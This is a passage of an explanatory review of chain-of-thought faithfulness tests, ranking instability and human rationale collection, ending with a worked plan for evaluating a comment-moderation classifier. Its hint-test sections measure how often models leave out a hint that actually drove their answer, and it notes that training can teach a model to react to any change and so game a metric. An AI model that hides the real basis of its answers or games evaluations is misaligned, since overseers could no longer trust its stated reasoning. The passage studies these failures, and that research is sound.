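- A pipeline used the same detector, then had three language models vote on the chains where it found nothing. It counted 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. It counted 69.7%.

The table shows half of the models, with their ranks among all twelve in brackets.

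| Model | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% (1st) | 68.3% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% (2nd) | 89.9% (1st) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% (4th) | 74.8% (5th) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% (5th) | 84.9% (2nd) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% (12th) | 39.7% (12th) |

The Spearman correlation between the two full rankings is 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. With only twelve models, the true agreement could be anywhere from weak to strong. Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B account for most of the disagreement. The correlation among the other ten models is 0.93, although dropping the two worst cases would raise almost any correlation.

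Two methods can produce similar overall rates and still rank models differently. The keyword detector's overall rate is closer to Sonnet's than to the pipeline's, but its ranking of the models correlates at only 0.63 with Sonnet's and at 0.99 with the pipeline's. The pipeline keeps every keyword match, so its ranking mostly follows the detector's.

Young attributes the disagreement to the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. For example, a chain may mention that a professor suggested B, then describe a careful analysis and conclude that B is correct. The pipeline counts this chain as faithful because it mentions the hint, but Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because it presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. The gap is largest for sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion. The pipeline counted 97.3% of these chains as faithful, and Sonnet counted 53.9%.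 For hints in the form of grading code, the rates were 80.6% and 77.7%.

Young's counts suggest that some of the gap is measurement error, although he concludes that it is not. A chain can't present a hint as a reason without mentioning it at least indirectly, so if both judges were accurate, every chain that passed Sonnet's stricter standard would also pass the pipeline's. That is nearly true for sycophancy hints, where 2 chains passed only with Sonnet and 883 passed only with the pipeline. Across all hint types, however, 722 of the 2,768 disagreements are chains that passed only with Sonnet. In each of those cases, either the pipeline missed a mention or Sonnet identified one that wasn't there. In one chain, Sonnet classified a reference to the "expected format" of the answer as an allusion to hidden metadata. The other 2,046 disagreements could come from the different standards or from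 further errors, and Young had no human labels to separate them.

The models were also judged on different cases, from 554 to 1,308 per model, because each was scored only where a hint had changed its answer. Suppose two models report hints at identical rates with Sonnet as the judge, 54% for sycophancy hints and 79% for hints that offer unethically obtained information. If sycophancy hints make up 70% of one model's cases and 30% of the other's, the models score 61.5% and 71.5%. The 10-point gap would come entirely from which hints changed each model's answers. Comparing models separately for each type of hint would remove this effect.

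### Scoring only correct answers

Some researchers choose which cases to score by whether the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, reviewed 18 papers and found that the selection rules vary, sometimes between two analyses in the same paper. They show how scoring only correct answers changes the result.

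Let *C* be 1 if the model's original answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Let *A* be 1 if its answer changes in the right way after the researcher alters a step, and 0 otherwise. The score over all cases is *F*pop = P(*A* = 1), and the score over correct answers is *F*sel = P(*A* = 1 | *C* = 1). The difference between them is:

$$\Delta = F_{\text{sel}} - F_{\text{pop}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}$$

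The covariance is the share of cases where both *A* and *C* are 1, minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the model passes the faithfulness test more often on questions it answers correctly. In that case, counting only correct answers raises the faithfulness score.

The increase can differ between models, which is how a ranking reverses. In this invented example, each model answers 100 questions.

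| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 80 |
| Correct answers that pass the test | 40 | 48 |
| Wrong answers that pass the test | 5 | 12 |
| Score over all answers | 45% | **60%** |
| Score over correct answers | **80%** | 60% |

For model X, the covariance is 0.40 − 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.175, and dividing by 0.50 gives the increase of 0.35. For model Y, the covariance is 0.48 − 0.60 × 0.80 = 0, so the score doesn't change. Both scores are accurate for both models, but they describe different sets of answers.

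Pan and Pan also construct an example in which two models swap ranks, as one's score rises from 45% to 50.4% and the other's falls from 70% to 30.8%. The example is extreme because it assumes that reasoning without a shortcut leads to a correct answer only 0.1% of the time, and the second model gets about 2.5% of its answers right. When they compared the second model with 39,999 hypothetical rivals, the ranking reversed in 40.6% of the comparisons. That share fell to 3.6% when they raised the success rate of reasoning without a shortcut to 5%, and at 10% only three comparisons reversed.

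Their experiments with real models used arithmetic problems in which each step depends on earlier ones. GLM-5.3 scored 50.7% over all 1,000 problems and 58.1% over those it answered correctly. The three other models that made mistakes also scored higher on correct answers, but only one of those increases was statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked first of the four over all answers and third over correct answers. The top three scores over correct answers were within 0.7 percentage points of each other, so the change in ranking may be noise.

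The formula holds for any test, but the arithmetic experiment is a doubtful measure of faithfulness. The researchers changed a value in the problem, presented it as a new task, and checked whether the model solved it, without editing the model's own chain of thought. A model that is bad at arithmetic will often fail both versions, however faithful its reasoning is. *A* and *C* would then be correlated simply because both measure accuracy.

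Pan and Pan recommend scoring all answers wherever possible, but this isn't always an option in hint tests. Young used only wrong hints and kept only the cases where the model followed them, so every answer he scored was wrong. A ranking from his data may differ from one based on correct answers, even with the same judge.

### Agreement between measures of answer change

Some choices matter much less. Resck and colleagues applied the four alteration tests to 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages with four models. To measure the effect on the answer, they recorded the fall in the model's confidence, the fall in the logarithm of its confidence, and whether the answer changed.

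These measures can conflict in principle. In this invented example, each question has four options.

| | Confidence before | Confidence after | Fall | Fall in logarithm | Answer changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | **0.30** | 0.41 | No |
| Chain 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.69** | **Yes** |

In practice, the measures mostly agreed. Across individual chains, every pair had a Pearson correlation (which compares values, not ranks) of at least 0.67. The two confidence measures ranked the chains almost identically, with Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 1.00. This agreement is narrow because both measures use the same two numbers from the same altered chain. It suggests that the choice of scale is a minor source of disagreement, but it is not evidence about whether hint tests and alteration tests agree.

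Agreement between models was lower. For each pair of models, Resck and colleagues checked whether the languages and subjects with high scores for one model also had high scores for the other. Average correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.52, so researchers can predict only roughly where one model will rely most on its chain of thought from where another does.

A broader and more stable pattern was that scores rose more steeply for factual questions than for reasoning questions as the amount of text in a language fell. This held in eleven of twelve combinations of test and measure, and was statistically significant in seven. On factual questions, replacing one word with its opposite noticeably changed the model's confidence for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. The researchers had expected a model to rely more on its reasoning when it can't recall the answer, as with factual questions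 in a language for which it has seen little text.

On factual questions, Early Answering was the only one of the four tests that didn't show a significant rise in languages with less text. The Yoruba results also involve a strong selection effect, because only 35% of the models' Yoruba outputs were valid, compared with 97% in English.

### Training for one test

Training a model for one alteration test improved its score on another in only about two thirds of the cases that Sun and colleagues examined. They left hint tests out of the experiment because the results of those tests depend on how researchers detect a mention of the hint.

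The clearest conflict was between Adding Mistakes and Paraphrasing. Training for Adding Mistakes worsened the Paraphrasing score in eight of twelve cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two tests reward different behaviour. A model does well on Adding Mistakes by responding to changes in its reasoning, and on Paraphrasing by giving the same answer when only the wording changes. A model could learn to react to any change, which would raise its Adding Mistakes score and lower its Paraphrasing score.

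Merging trained models made the conflict more visible. These are the scores of three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. Higher scores are better on the first three tests, and scores closer to zero are better on Paraphrasing.

| Version | Early Answering | Adding Mistakes | Filler Tokens | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Trained for Early Answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | **−0.004** |
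| Merged from models trained for Early Answering and Filler Tokens | **0.376** | **0.226** | **0.380** | −0.040 |

The merged version ranks first on three tests and last on the fourth. A benchmark that averaged all four would hide this.

The amount of transfer also depends on the dataset. Training for Adding Mistakes improved another alteration score in 7 of 18 cases on the science questions, the fewest of the four tests, but in 14 of 18 cases on a set of logic questions, the most of the four.

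Training for a test that changes the model instead of the text improved other scores more reliably. This test makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Training for it improved scores on the other metrics in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions. Training for an alteration test also improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, so the tests seem to have something in common. After reading the trained models' outputs, Sun and colleagues conclude that the gains shared between alteration tests came mostly from chains of thought that fit their answers better.

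Sun's doubts about relying on a single metric appear in a thesis that reprints this experiment as a chapter, so they are not separate evidence.

Wang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 37% in overall faithfulness over the strongest earlier training methods. Their training includes examples in which a different chain of thought leads to a different answer to the same question, and one of their tests swaps the chain in the same way. Some improvement on that test is therefore expected, as with LIME on deletion tests.

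### Self-explanations compared with other methods

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tests explanation methods on entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. Using three language models and ten datasets, it compares explanations that the models wrote themselves with explanations from methods that alter the records and run the model many times.

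They tested two forms of explanation. For attributions, they removed the features with the highest attribution scores and measured how quickly the model's F1 score fell. For counterfactual explanations, which propose changes that would reverse the decision, they made the changes and counted how often the decision reversed. Among the models' own explanations, ChatGPT-5 produced the best attributions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the best counterfactuals. No single ranking of the models fits both results, but the results don't contradict each other because the tests measure different forms of explanation.

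The models' own attributions also varied with the prompt. For the same decision, the Kendall correlation between attributions from different prompts averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5 and was often between 0 and 0.5 for the other two models. Asking a model with different prompts therefore amounts to using different explanation methods, which may rank differently.

The methods that run the model many times were significantly more trustworthy than the self-explanations. Part of this advantage is built into the counterfactual test, which counts reversals of the model's decision. One of these methods, Minun, changes a record until the decision reverses. These methods also require a lot of computation, so Teofili and colleagues propose a hybrid that asks the model which features matter and then alters only those. The hybrid matched their quality with as little as a tenth of the computation, so even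 self-explanations that score poorly can help to find better explanations.

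## How to collect rationales and interpret scores for one task

Suppose a website removes every comment that a classifier flags as a personal attack and shows the commenter the phrases behind the decision. The website's operators need an explanation method that identifies those phrases correctly. They also want to know whether the classifier relies on insults or on words that tend to appear near them.

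Only the question about the classifier's reasons requires human rationales. Faithfulness tests don't need them, and in their survey *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) advise against using human rationales as a benchmark for faithfulness. Testing faithfulness without rationales also saves money, because the website can use thousands of unannotated comments. WikiAttack has 115,859 comments but human rationales for only 1,049 of them.

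Nobody has tested the steps below as a complete sequence, so their order is a proposal, as are the thresholds in the comment example.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide what the rationale claims | Argument, and proofs that tests can disagree |
| 2. Ask for all the evidence or just enough | Argument, and experiments on wording |
| 3. Choose words, phrases or sentences | Very little evidence |
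| 4. Set a rule for labels that rest on absence | Argument, and scores on WikiAttack |
| 5. Recruit varied annotators and run a pilot | Experiments, and the experience of dataset builders |
| 6. Fix the metric, removal method and summary in advance | Experiments in which these choices changed rankings |
| 7. Score each class separately | Experiments |
| 8. Add random and known-answer baselines | Experiments |
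| 9. Repeat over training runs and compute intervals | Standard statistics, and experiments on random seeds |
| 10. Declare a winner, a tie or no ranking | A proposal |

### What the rationale claims

As Shanklin and colleagues argue, the purpose of an explanation should determine what it means. An author whose comment was removed wants to know what to change. The rationale should therefore mean "the classifier flagged your comment because of these phrases and would not have flagged it without them". If it included only one of two insults, the author could delete that insult, repost the comment and have it removed again.

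Comprehensiveness fits this claim because it measures how far the probability of "attack" falls when the phrases are removed. Long rationales tend to score better, so every method gets the same length limit, such as a third of the comment's words. If a moderator only had to confirm that a flagged comment contains an attack, one phrase could be enough, and sufficiency would be the better test.

### All the evidence or just enough

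Suppose an explanation method highlights "idiot", "moron" and "wrong" in the invented comment "You idiot, the date is wrong. Go back to school, moron." Its agreement with a human annotator's rationale depends on the website's instructions about what to mark. Precision is the share of the method's highlighted words that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of the annotator's marked words that the method also highlighted.

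| Instruction | Words the annotator marks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attack, as whole phrases | "You idiot", "Go back to school, moron" | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Every attack, as single words | "idiot", "moron" | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Enough to justify the label | "You idiot" | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations and found that typical instructions call for short, sufficient highlights rather than complete ones. They consider an incomplete highlight valid but argue that it isn't a fair standard for grading a method designed to return all the evidence. For existing data, Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to rely on precision when people marked all the evidence and the method returns only a few items, and on recall in the opposite case.

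The exact wording of the instructions matters too. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, gave online workers 100 film-review snippets with their correct labels, under seven versions of the instructions. They measured how well five explanation methods agreed with the workers using Cohen's kappa, where a higher value means more agreement. The table shows the three methods with the highest agreement.

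| Instruction | Share of words marked | Gradients | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words whose removal would lower your confidence | 21% | 0.42 | **0.47** | 0.42 |
| Words critical for predicting the sentiment | 29% | 0.42 | 0.40 | **0.43** |
| Parts that support the sentiment | 32% | 0.39 | **0.42** | 0.40 |
| Words that support the sentiment | 36% | **0.42** | 0.39 | 0.41 |
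| Parts that support it, with short examples | 36% | **0.42** | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Parts critical for predicting the sentiment | 38% | **0.42** | 0.35 | **0.42** |
| Parts that support it, with long examples | 45% | **0.41** | 0.34 | **0.41** |

Integrated Gradients ranks first with two of the wordings and third with the other five. Its agreement with the workers falls almost steadily as they mark more words, so the length of the rationales may matter more than the wording. Many of the gaps are small enough to be noise in a sample of 100 texts, and most of the patterns did not appear again on a set of common-sense questions.

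The removal wording is a poor choice for comments with several attacks, although it also produced the highest agreement between workers on the film reviews. Removing "You idiot" would hardly lower anyone's confidence that the example is an attack, because "moron" is still there. An annotator who applied the rule literally to each insult in turn could mark neither.

A safer instruction would be "Mark every phrase that would be a personal attack even if the rest of the comment were harmless." It is just as concrete, and it works when the evidence is redundant. It can miss attacks that build up over several sentences, so annotators also need a way to link phrases that are insulting only in combination. This proposed wording needs a pilot.

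### Words, phrases or sentences

Few experiments can guide the choice of unit. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite one in which people preferred short passages to single words, and warn against comparing rationales that use different units. In the toxic-language dataset from *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), annotators could mark either individual words or the whole sentence.

In the comment example, phrases work better than single words or whole sentences. "Go back to school" contains no insulting word, and a sentence can mix an insult with a legitimate correction. The website could split every comment into phrases beforehand and use the same list for the annotators and the explanation methods. Most methods score words, so the website would also have to add up or average the scores within each phrase. Adding favours long phrases, and averaging can let positive and negative scores cancel. This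 choice can change the ranking of the methods, as Atanasova and colleagues found when they combined the numbers within each word.

### Comments with no attack to mark

Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend checking whether highlighting can justify a label before collecting highlights for it. They conclude that it can't for the no-attack label in WikiAttack, since annotators can't highlight the absence of an attack.

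Dataset builders handle such labels differently. In *X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate-speech dataset in Hindi, Telugu and English, annotators mark no words in harmless posts. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) quotes e-SNLI instructions that set a different rule for each label. As the e-SNLI results suggested, the marked words can reveal the label under such rules.

For the website, the simplest rule is to have annotators tick "no attack" on harmless comments and mark no text. The tick shows that they judged the comment rather than skipped it. The website then leaves harmless comments out of every average that compares methods with human rationales, since these comments have no marked text to compare. It can still check the classifier's "harmless" predictions by inserting an insult into each comment and counting how often the prediction changes.

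### Choosing annotators

Careless work is common on crowdsourcing platforms. Chiang and Lee told workers that they would reject any submission with no marked words. When they admitted workers with approval rates above 80%, about 17% of submissions on the common-sense questions were still empty. Raising the threshold to 95% reduced this to 1.7%, but some workers above that threshold marked only the first word or chose words at random. Even some of the platform's "master" workers did consistently poor work. Chiang and Lee finally chose workers by hand, based on ten trial tasks.

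One prolific annotator can also distort a dataset. Wiegreffe and Marasović found the same irrelevant explanation, about rivers and valleys, attached to 529 questions in CoS-E, probably by one person. They recommend a large pool of annotators and several rationales for each text.

Careful annotators also differ. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, collected labels and rationales from 744 people in six groups, defined by two age ranges and three ethnic categories. The groups marked different words even in texts that all six labelled the same way. Explanations of sixteen language models, produced with two methods, generally matched the rationales of older and white annotators better on reviews, but not on common-sense questions. The agreement score (F1, where higher is better) averaged 0.29, and the gap between a model's best and worst group averaged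 0.054. A benchmark that recruits from one group could therefore favour whichever method highlights the words that group marks.

Jakobsen and colleagues asked people to explain labels they had chosen themselves, and Wiegreffe and Marasović also prefer to collect the label and the explanation from the same person. This seems to lower agreement between annotators. In *ER-Test* (2022), the overlap between rationales was 0.78 when annotators only explained a label and 0.66 when they also chose it. Higher agreement is not necessarily better, because someone who explains a label they disagree with is guessing at another person's reasons.

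The website could have three people label and mark each comment, and have every group it wants to compare mark a shared set of a few hundred comments. Three people per comment are too few to separate a group's view from one person's. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) acknowledge this limit in their study of hate-speech labels, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*. They recommend including people from the communities that the comments target. Because the work exposes these people to abuse, they also recommend fair pay, clear content warnings, voluntary participation and mental-health support.

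### The pilot

The pilot should use the same screen as the main study. *Explaining Why* (Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, 2022) found that the interface and the task greatly affected which rationales people chose, and that individuals varied widely.

Agreement on labels and agreement on rationales need separate measurements. Muscato and colleagues report both using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for rationales in HateXplain, an English hate-speech dataset, compared with 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for rationales in a Portuguese one with two expert annotators. Muhumuza and colleagues studied HateXplain posts that annotators split between "hate speech" and "offensive". Pairs of annotators who chose different labels shared 59% of the words that either had marked, compared with 57% for pairs who chose the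 same label. Evidently, people can cite the same words and disagree about how bad they are.

Low agreement doesn't always call for better instructions. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, sorts disagreements into four types, which would look like this for the website:

- An error: one annotator overlooked "moron". Clearer instructions or more practice may help.
- An orthogonal disagreement, where both answers are right: told to mark just enough, one person marks "You idiot" and the other marks "moron".
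- A conditional disagreement, which follows from an earlier one: a person who considers the comment harmless marks nothing. Measuring rationale agreement only where the labels match removes these cases.
- A disjunct disagreement, which fits none of the other types: two people read "Go back to school" and differ on whether it is an attack. The website should keep both answers.

In *X-MuTeST*, extra guidance sessions and repeated annotation raised agreement from an initial 61% to 80%, depending on the round. Guidance can also teach people to repeat the organisers' opinion, so the website should use it to remove errors and leave disagreements alone when the rationales don't overlap. The website can check whether each annotator is consistent by repeating some pilot comments in the final batch. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*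 (2024) did this with three texts, but that is too few for a reliable figure, and thirty would be better.

The final dataset should include each annotator's marks, any combined version, and the exact instructions. Agreement between annotators also gives the website a reference point, since a method is unlikely to match annotators much better than they match each other. Several studies reviewed by Herrewijnen and colleagues found that asking for rationales at most doubles the annotation time for simple tasks.

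### Fixing the test in advance

Before scoring any method, the website's team writes down the metric, the length limit, how it removes words and how it averages the results. Otherwise the team could try several settings and keep the one that favours its preferred method.

Muscato and colleagues compared two ways of training hate-speech classifiers with human rationales, SRA and MRP. On the Portuguese dataset, their ranking depended on how the test altered the input. When the test removed the top words outright, the best comprehensiveness was 0.454 for SRA and 0.299 for MRP. When it instead disturbed every word in proportion to its attention weight, MRP led by 0.606 to 0.554. These rankings compare trained models rather than explanation methods, and they come from a single random seed.

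The method for summarising repeated runs also needs to be specified. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, evaluated 25 training runs ten times each. The run with the best single result did not have the best average.

For the comments, the website uses comprehensiveness, removing at most a third of the words in each comment and averaging the scores over all comments that the classifier flags. It runs the test once by deleting the words and once by replacing them with a mask token, and it accepts a ranking only if both versions support it.

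The evaluation reports harmless predictions separately, with the null difference for each class to show how far removing words could have lowered the probability. It also separates flagged comments that are real attacks from those flagged by mistake, whose writers are the most likely to complain. Comments that divided the annotators should have their own row. In HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues found that a standard classifier was right on 80% of the posts that annotators agreed about but only 58% of the posts they disagreed about.

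### Baselines

The random baseline picks phrases by chance, up to the same length limit. If it scores about as well as the real methods, the scores probably reflect damaged text rather than lost evidence.

For a known-answer baseline, the website can plant the evidence itself:

1. Give every comment a random label.
2. Insert the made-up word "velk" into comments labelled "attack" and "dorn" into the rest.
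3. Train a new copy of the classifier on these comments and check that it is nearly always right on unseen ones. Nothing else predicts the labels, so it must be using the planted words.
4. Check that comments with neither word get a probability of about 0.5. Otherwise the copy may be treating the absence of "dorn" as an attack.
5. Score two rationales for each "attack" prediction, one containing "velk" and one containing an ordinary phrase of the same length, preferably an insult. Count how often the metric favours "velk".

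This measures diagnosticity using a wrong answer that is more plausible than random numbers. The website might require a success rate of 90%. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, because one planted word is easier to detect than an attack spread over several phrases, and the copy is not the classifier the website uses.

The explanation methods need a separate check. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that researchers report how the explanations change after randomising the model's weights or its training labels. A method whose explanations hardly change with the weights can't support strong claims about how a particular model reasons.

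### Training runs and intervals

The website retrains its classifier every month, so testing one trained classifier isn't enough. It needs a method that keeps outscoring the others from one training run to the next. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), researchers trained 50 models on the same data with different random seeds. Even on a fixed test set, SHAP's ranking of feature importance was unstable for 23% of feature pairs. This instability doesn't necessarily change how the explanation methods rank, but the website can only find out by repeating the tests across training runs.

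The website trains ten copies with different seeds. For each copy, it subtracts one method's average score from the other's, using the same comments for both. With *n* copies, the interval for the difference is:

$$\bar{d} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *d̄* is the average difference, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, and *t* depends on the number of copies and comparisons. With ten copies and one pair of methods, *t* is 2.26 for a 95% interval. With three methods there are three pairs, and *t* rises to 2.93 to keep the chance of an error in any of the three intervals at 5%. The formula covers only variation between training runs. This is adequate if the website scores several thousand comments, but if it scores a few hundred, it should resample the comments too.

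*Position* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning benchmarks, argues that a ranking needs accurate intervals that do not overlap. When both methods explain the same copies, an interval for the difference between their scores is more sensitive than a comparison of their separate intervals. If both methods' scores rise and fall together from copy to copy, the separate intervals can overlap even though one method does better on every copy.

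The same paper reports that its intervals were unreliable with fewer than 100 seeds for each combination of algorithm and environment. Text classifiers may vary less between runs, but ten copies is a minimum chosen to limit computation, and a close result needs more copies.

### When to declare a winner

The website also has to decide how large a difference matters. Here it chooses a margin of 0.05, so it ignores differences of less than five percentage points in the probability of "attack". The rule is then:

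- **Winner:** the whole interval lies above 0.05, both when the website deletes words and when it masks them.
- **Tie:** the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05 in both versions.
- **No ranking:** anything else, or a metric that fails either baseline.

A tie is evidence that two methods perform about equally well, so the website can choose the cheaper one, whereas no ranking means that the evidence doesn't show how the methods compare.

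In the first invented case, methods A, B and C have average comprehensiveness scores of 0.52, 0.38 and 0.36 when the website deletes words, and random phrases score 0.17. The planted word scores higher in 96% of pairs. The table gives the differences over ten copies, with intervals in brackets.

| Pair | Words deleted | Words masked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.19) | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.17) | A wins |
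| A − C | 0.16 (0.10 to 0.22) | 0.13 (0.08 to 0.18) | A wins |
| B − C | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.04) | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | Tie |

For A and B, the standard deviation with deletion is 0.05, so the interval is 0.14 ± 2.93 × 0.05/√10, or 0.14 ± 0.05. Method A ranks first, and B and C share second place. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) suggests a similar solution for ranking features, since a coarser ranking in tiers may still hold when the order of some neighbouring features is uncertain.

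In the second case, a team compares methods D and E on one trained copy, finds that D leads by 0.06, and announces D as the better method. The website then repeats the comparison.

| Comparison | D − E |
|---|---|
| One copy, words deleted | 0.06 |
| Ten copies, words deleted | 0.01 (−0.07 to 0.09) |
| Ten copies, words masked | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.03) |

The lead came mostly from a lucky training run. Both intervals extend beyond the margin, so the website can neither rank the methods nor call them tied. With deletion, it would need about 32 copies to establish a tie, assuming the average and spread stayed the same. More copies might also show that E is better when the website masks words, and then the answer would depend on whether masking or deletion better matches how authors edit comments. Deletion would be the better match because authors delete words, but the website should have decided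 this before seeing the scores.

### How common failures appear in the results

| Failure | What the results look like |
|---|---|
| Annotators marked one attack, but the methods return all of them | High recall and low precision for every method |
| One annotator did careless work on many comments | Agreement changes noticeably without that person's marks |
| The annotators came from a narrow group | Methods change places when another group's rationales replace the first group's |
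| The classifier predicts "harmless" by default | Empty rationales look sufficient, and the null difference is small |
| The metric responds to damaged text | Random phrases score nearly as well as the best method |
| The way of removing words determines the order | Deleting and masking give different winners |
| A method works like the metric | It leads on comprehensiveness but is worse than its rivals at finding the planted word |
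| The result depends on a lucky training run | The leader changes between copies |
| The length limit suits one method | The order changes when the limit moves from a third to a fifth of the words |

Some of these patterns have more than one cause. For instance, high recall with low precision can also mean that the methods highlight irrelevant words, so the website's staff have to read a sample of the comments before concluding that the instructions are at fault.

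Low agreement with annotators may reflect a problem with the classifier rather than the explanation method. Suppose method A scores best on comprehensiveness and finds the planted word, but often highlights "school" in comments that contain no insult, where annotators never mark it. Most likely, the classifier learned to associate the word with attacks, and method A correctly shows this. Switching to a method that agrees better with the annotators would hide the problem from people whose comments were removed. The website should fix the classifier instead.
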